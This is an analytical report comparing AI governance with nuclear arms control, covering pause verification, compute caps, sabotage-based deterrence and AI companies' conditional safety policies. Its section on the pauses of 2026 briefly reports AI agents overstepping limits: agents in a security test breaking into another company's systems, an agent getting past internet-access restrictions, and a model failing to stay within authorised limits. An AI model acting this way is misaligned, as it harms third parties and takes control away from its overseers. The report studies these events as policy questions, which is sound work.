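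A fixed end date is easy to check, but companies could use the time before it to prepare to race as soon as the limits expire. A council of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough, but governments may not want to hand over the decision. Finke recommends combining the two. The agreement would run for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for relaxing the limits. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far, while the INF Treaty required six months' notice.

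A pause could run into the bishops' problem with nuclear deterrence. If nobody agrees on what counts as safe, a temporary halt can become permanent, or a government that is tired of waiting can declare the conditions met. Slowed scaling avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't need a restart date.

### Doubts about the comparison

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, nuclear negotiations between the superpowers produced nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the hotline and the test ban came within nine months of it. Chinese leaders have had no similar scare with AI. According to the article, they are far less likely to accept limits on their own AI development than they were to agree in 2024 that humans will control nuclear weapons.

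This is a good reason to expect slow progress, though one crisis is weak evidence for a general rule. Both superpowers had already joined the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica, but nobody was planning to fight a war there, so the treaty is a poor guide to whether countries will limit something they badly want. The AI incidents of 2026 also frightened American companies more than they seem to have frightened Beijing.

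The Dossier makes a more basic objection. It argues that AI gives off nothing a satellite could detect, that no inspectors could verify compliance across China, and that a deal would amount to "unilateral technological disarmament". It compares such a deal to the Paris climate agreement, in which, it says, the United States promised early cuts while China promised to let its emissions peak around 2030. But a pause that relied on counting chips and controlling the machines that make them wouldn't depend on trust the way a climate pledge does. The objection is much stronger against the July statement, which set out no way to check compliance.

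Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, replies that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and brakes that each side could enforce. The Center for American Progress also bases its case on mutual self-interest. Arms control never required the superpowers to trust each other, but they did have to want the same limit, and each could usually see for itself whether the other was keeping it. Enforceable brakes on AI would have to work inside the other country's data centres. Engineers have proposed systems in which each government holds a key to the other's chips, but Finke assumes that signatories won't have such systems.

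Another difference from nuclear weapons is that a new AI model might escape human control and endanger its own makers, whereas a new missile hardly endangered the country that built it. This gives AI's makers a reason to stop even if their rival doesn't. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if one country advances alone. If it were above 34 per cent, a country that cheated successfully would get less than 2.5 and would do better by keeping the agreement. The Prisoner's Dilemma would become a Stag Hunt, and each government would mainly need confidence that the other saw the danger too. Shared tests and incident reports could then do more for a pause than penalties.

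That possibility depends on governments believing the risk is high. Finke suggests that states accepted international nuclear inspections because their leaders thought the danger of nuclear war was unacceptable. He cites President Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. No comparable statement about AI by an American or Chinese leader underlies the current talks.

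Money also makes restraint harder in AI. Few people besides the manufacturers lost income when a government cancelled a missile. Trump has said that he would accept some AI rules, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A pause that leaves existing models in use would protect part of that value, but investors have also paid for models that don't exist yet.

### What the governments have agreed

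American public opinion is one similarity with the 1980s. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Support for the nuclear freeze averaged 72 per cent in 1983. But the freeze polls asked about a policy, while the AI poll asked only how people felt about the pace of development, so it is weak evidence of how many would accept a treaty with China.

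The US and Chinese governments have held talks on AI, but they have not agreed to limit its development. They held their first talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents affirmed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*. Talks resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, led by Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). The two sides agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The next meeting was to take place by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and China's foreign ministry said that it was willing to continue (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through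 inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The closest nuclear precedent for the incident channel is the 1963 hotline, which helped leaders talk in a crisis but did not limit weapons.

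On 19 November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. Bessent announced this on American television, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The understanding restricts how armies use AI, so it is nearer to a no-first-use promise than to a freeze.

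Both leaders have spoken in favour of some restraint. Trump said that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). Xi said that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to a Chinese summary quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But Trump also said that "whoever wins SI [superintelligence] wins", and he opposes any "globalist regulation" that would stifle it. Days before the summit, his administration restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres, further limiting China's computing power without asking for anything in return. So far, American policy has relied more on such controls than on offers of mutual restraint.

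The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, again under the trade talks, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. A trade dispute could therefore interrupt it, as American arms sales to Taiwan led China to suspend nuclear talks in 2024. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Washington says China hasn't kept its promise to ease supplies of rare earths. Chipmakers need these materials, and a hardwired pause would also have to control them. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

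## Do AI capability caps and company safety promises resemble minimum deterrence or no-first-use?

A capability cap would limit how powerful AI models may become, much as minimum deterrence limits the size of an arsenal, whereas a pause limits when companies may train new models. Some AI companies have promised not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which somewhat resembles a promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

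Both parallels are inferences from nuclear history, because researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons have mostly looked at other parts of that history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover early attempts to control a new technology, security strategy, international agreements and domestic safety rules. Deterrence comes up under security strategy, but neither minimum deterrence nor no-first-use is a separate topic.

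### What a cap would limit

Computing power is easier to measure than a model's abilities, so most proposals would cap the number of calculations, or operations, used to train a model. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would stop anyone from training a model above a chosen limit. They note that regulatory proposals often cite initial ceilings of 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster of chips. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the training ceiling in about 28 hours.

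Existing rules that use compute thresholds don't cap training. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations takes on extra duties but may continue training. Al Ramiah and colleagues want limits that nobody can exceed, using chips that count their own operations, licences that expire, a register of chips, identity checks on buyers and production quotas. They acknowledge that some of these measures, particularly the changes to the chips, still need development.

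The alternative is to cap what a system can do, as OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that capability tests could serve as the main trigger, because testers can only look for dangers that someone has thought of.

But a fixed ceiling on computing power would not hold ability steady. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given model every year, then in three years a company could stay under the ceiling and train a model that would take eight times the ceiling today. Regulators would have to lower the ceiling to about 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations by then to keep ability at the same level. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the ceiling regularly, and suggest lowering it when a model matches earlier performance with less computing power. They do not specify which tests the experts should use.

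Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher at Anthropic writing for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that new methods are harder to monitor than chips, so any chips that escape the controls become more powerful as methods improve. Nuclear ceilings had a similar weakness, since each side improved the missiles it was allowed, but new missiles took years to build and test.

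### Does extra capability stop being useful?

Minimum deterrence depends on the claim that, beyond some point, more weapons add almost nothing to deterrence. There is some evidence for this in an estimate by McNamara's analysts that a second hundred warheads would kill fewer than half as many people as the first hundred, because a country has a limited number of cities to destroy.

It is hard to find a similar limit for AI. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power behind the top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, or about 4.5 times a year. Companies would hardly have kept paying for that growth if better models had stopped being worth having. Each increase may bring a smaller improvement than the last, but even a small one can matter if the aim is to outdo a rival.

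Supporters of the two policies therefore give different reasons for stopping. Advocates of minimum deterrence think extra weapons are useless, so a country can give them up alone and lose little. Advocates of a cap usually think extra capability would be very useful and also dangerous. A country is much less likely to give up something that useful unless its rivals do the same.

A cap would be closer to minimum deterrence if governments could identify a level of AI that was good enough to defend a country. For biological and chemical weapons, more capability may not help the defender much. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025), Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities" if AI helped amateurs make such weapons. A cap on that ability would do little to weaken a country's defence.

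Cyberattacks are a harder case, because defenders and attackers use the same skill. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the defender's AI finds and repairs 80 of them. If the attacker's AI searches independently and also finds 80 per cent, it will find about 16 of the 20 that remain. If it improves to 99 per cent, it will find nearly all 20. The attacker gains little from improving, so the defender could name a level of capability that was good enough.

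Suppose instead that some flaws are harder to find than others, and both models find the easiest first. An attacker who also finds 80 per cent then finds nothing the defender missed, while one who finds 99 per cent finds 19 such flaws. The defender has to keep up with the attacker, so no fixed level of capability is enough. Real flaws probably lie somewhere between the two cases.

Burke's submarines avoided this problem because new Soviet missiles didn't make them easier to find. The nearest equivalent in computer security may be keeping a power station's controls off the internet, which protects them from many attacks however good the attacker's AI is. That makes it easier to say when a power station is safe enough than when a country's AI models are good enough.

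### Deterring a race by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang borrowed more directly from nuclear strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They named their proposal "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or perhaps by bombing data centres. As Hatz explains, each country would hold back because its own AI infrastructure was open to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for the United States to become more competitive in AI and to keep dangerous systems away from rogue groups.

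The scheme resembles minimum deterrence in that a country wouldn't need to match its rival's AI, only to have enough means to disable the rival's project. Planners could estimate how much is enough by counting data centres, as Burke counted targets. But the scheme works only if data centres are vulnerable to attack, whereas minimum deterrence needs weapons that can survive one. Hiding data centres would therefore weaken the deterrent, although hiding missiles made nuclear war less likely. Carlsmith mentions that countries could agree to build data centres so that they stay open to attack if cooperation breaks down. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences similarly kept both superpowers exposed to retaliation.

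Critics, including analysts at RAND, doubted that rivals would know when to strike or that a strike would work. Some of the research Hatz reviews supports these doubts. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. A company can also copy a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so bombing the data centre may come too late.

In Li Gan's model of an AI agreement, cheating isn't worthwhile if it fails at least 32 per cent of the time. This suggests how effective the sabotage would have to be, assuming it leaves the cheat no better off than an open race would. If rivals had a 60 per cent chance of noticing a secret project in time, and an attack had a 70 per cent chance of working, they could stop 42 per cent of projects, which is enough. If the cheat expected them to order the attack only half the time, the figure would fall to 21 per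 cent, which is below the threshold.

A government might well hesitate to attack a country that had attacked nobody and might have nuclear weapons. Another work in Hatz's review, by Seth Baum and colleagues, suggests that AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. But this would weaken the threat of sabotage. If China believed that the United States would retaliate, it would be less willing to sabotage an American project, so the United States would have less reason to hold back.

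Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies a vocabulary for strategy, warnings about what failed and examples of ambitious proposals. But several differences matter for a cap on AI. A warhead has one purpose, while a cap on AI would also hold back medicine and industry. Private companies lead AI development, and governments disagree more about its dangers than they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. According to one work Hatz reviews, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in limiting the spread of weapons. Another work models technology races and finds particular dangers when competitors are closely matched, as they would be if both reached the cap.

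### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, later counted twelve developers with published safety policies. In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic described its original commitment as one "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

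That version set thresholds of ability and matched each to a set of safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The procedure went roughly like this:

1. Anthropic would test a model fully if it was notably more capable than the last one so tested.
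2. If it couldn't show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the threshold as crossed and strengthen its safeguards.
3. If it couldn't do so at once, it would use temporary measures, such as blocking some answers.
4. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or, in the case of a security failure, delete its weights.
5. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

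Anthropic expected to need the stronger measures only rarely. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted its third level of safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4. But eight days earlier it had narrowed that level's security requirements, which no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders. It explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people tricking a model into giving forbidden help, and that theft by a few employees hardly affected that danger. That may be right, but the company could still redefine the safeguards shortly before it had to meet them.

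On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set out measures that Anthropic thought the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risks low, but added that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

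The company kept some unconditional promises, including its existing protections against helping amateurs make chemical or biological weapons. For the most advanced systems, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, has three commitments that depend on its rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
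| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times their cost. Anthropic would also consider the standard met if automated AI research had probably helped double the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year's progress equals a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the pace would equal an 81-fold increase.

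The most important change applies when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. The old policy bound it unless it had reason to think that a rival was behaving recklessly. Under the new one, its promise to delay takes effect only if it has good evidence of its own lead or its rivals' safety. Companies keep much of their work secret, so Anthropic will often lack that evidence, and the new promise won't apply where the old one would have.

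A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises worthless. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it to, but this isn't a promise, since any company is free to pause.

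### "Not first" and "not unless safe"

A "not unless safe" promise holds a company to a safety standard whatever its rivals do. A "not first" promise commits it only to not being the first to go ahead without safeguards. This is closer to no-first-use, which lets a country answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. Before 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies each combined the two kinds of promise.

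Anthropic's exception is in a footnote to its 2025 policy. The footnote says that if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) sets two danger levels. OpenAI may not release a model at the "High" level without sufficient safeguards. At the "Critical" level, it must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI may lower these requirements if a rival releases a model at either level without comparable protections. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than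 the rival.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended some protections for the whole industry. It warned that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

| Promise | Kind | If a rival goes ahead without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's main pledge, until February 2026 | Not unless safe | No change |
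| Anthropic's footnote to that pledge | Not first | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, even if the rival is only about to cross the threshold |
| OpenAI's High and Critical levels | Not unless safe | No change |
| OpenAI's rival clause | Not first | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, within limits |
| Google DeepMind's condition | Matching others | The company may not adopt the measures |
| Anthropic's promise when it is ahead, 2026 | Not unless safe, while it leads | The duty ends if the rival removes its lead |
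| Anthropic's promise when its rivals are safe, 2026 | Matching others | The duty no longer applies |

The difference between the two older exceptions resembles the dispute over no-first-use and "sole purpose". Anthropic could have acted on a forecast of what a rival would do, like a president who strikes missiles that seem about to launch, whereas OpenAI has to wait until the rival has acted. OpenAI's rule is safer, because companies can easily persuade themselves that a rival is about to be reckless.

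No-first-use also has a clearer condition than any of these promises. Everyone would know if a country had used a nuclear weapon, but a company has to judge whether its rival's safeguards are "comparable" and whether its own model is dangerous. Otherwise, company promises have much the same weaknesses as no-first-use. Outsiders can't easily check them, and the company can withdraw them. Rivals believed no-first-use promises only when relations were already fairly good or the country lacked the means to strike first. Neither is true of AI companies, which compete fiercely and are able to train the models they promise not to train.

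A company's promise will also be tested more often. A government can easily keep a no-first-use promise for sixty years because the occasion to break it may never come, while an AI company may cross a new threshold every year or two.

### When does a rival's recklessness excuse one's own?

Carlsmith gives a simple example of why one company or country might not want to hold back alone. In it, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your side builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, you do better by rushing too, because you reduce the risk and get a world you prefer.

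If the rival would hold back, whether to do the same depends on how bad it would be for the rival to dominate the world. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world your side leads is worth 1, a world the rival leads is worth *v*, and holding back together leads to an outcome halfway between your side leading and the rival leading. Rushing alone is worth 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2, so restraint is better if *v* is more than about 0.11. A government or company that thought a rival's victory almost as bad as extinction would still race, but one with a less extreme view would hold back. On these numbers most people face a Stag Hunt, and a promise to hold back if others do makes sense.

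The rival clauses also depend on a claim in Anthropic's footnote that, once a rival is behaving dangerously, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This is often true for misuse, since criminals who can already get help from one unguarded model gain little from a second. The claim is weaker for a loss of control over AI. If each of two companies has an independent 10 per cent chance of building a model that escapes control disastrously, the chance that at least one does is 19 per cent, nearly double the risk from one. Carlsmith similarly argues that a second developer rushing can add to the danger, because one developer's failure may not coincide with another's. OpenAI's condition that a change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk would rule out loosening in such a case, if the company applied it honestly.

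One of the two ways Carlsmith describes for a single actor to hold back is to "burn a lead", which means using its head start for safety work. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires this when the company is ahead. Burning a lead gains no more time than the length of the lead. If rivals keep their pace, a company four months ahead that needs a year for safety work will have done a third of it when they catch up.

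A company can also drop out of the race. The remaining companies would still pose the same danger, but Carlsmith lists several reasons to quit anyway. One is that a company might decide it must not be the one to destroy humanity, even if somebody else would. This is close to Grisez's view that some acts are wrong whatever the enemy does, and none of the rival clauses allows for this view. Another is that the company could still publish safety research that helps everyone, even from behind the frontier.

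He thinks domestic regulation is a more promising way to restrain companies than relying on each to act alone. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also suggested that no company could slow down without such regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies did stop some of their work in 2026, mostly after their own models had caused trouble. In July, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks, according to Axios, and wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it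 had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

OpenAI classed Astra as Critical for cyberattacks on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, in a version that refuses advanced requests for help with such attacks. That was 27 days after its first warning. Later in September, OpenAI paused other work on its most capable models after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. It then shelved the planned October release of a newer model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters.

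Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November it also postponed a flagship training run.

OpenAI's thresholds seem to have had some influence, since the company described the danger from Astra in its framework's terms and tightened its controls before release. OpenAI (2026) had confirmed in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But the company decided for itself when it had met the standard, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have treated the model differently without such a rule.

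Anthropic's pauses suggest that a company doesn't always need a promise to make it stop. Anthropic had already given up its firmer promise, and nothing in its published commitments obviously required the pauses. None of the companies waited for its rivals to stop as well, so one company can halt some work alone for a few weeks. The pauses were too short to test the 2026 policy's claim that a company can't reasonably stop for long while others continue.

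### Backing the promise

China once made its no-first-use promise more believable by storing warheads away from its missiles. An AI company can make its promises more believable by letting others see what it is doing. Anthropic's 2026 policy is stronger than the old one in this respect. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months and send some of these reports to outside reviewers. It must also show the complete report to at least 200 employees, who can report breaches anonymously, and it may not use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns. Soldiers who know their government plans to break a no-first-use promise have no such protection.

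These measures make broken promises easier to notice, but they don't stop a company from changing its promises. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the chief executive or a deputy decides, although the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the policy after consulting an outside trust. The policy's 2025 version required the company to publish changes before they took effect, but since 2026 it may publish them on the day they take effect.
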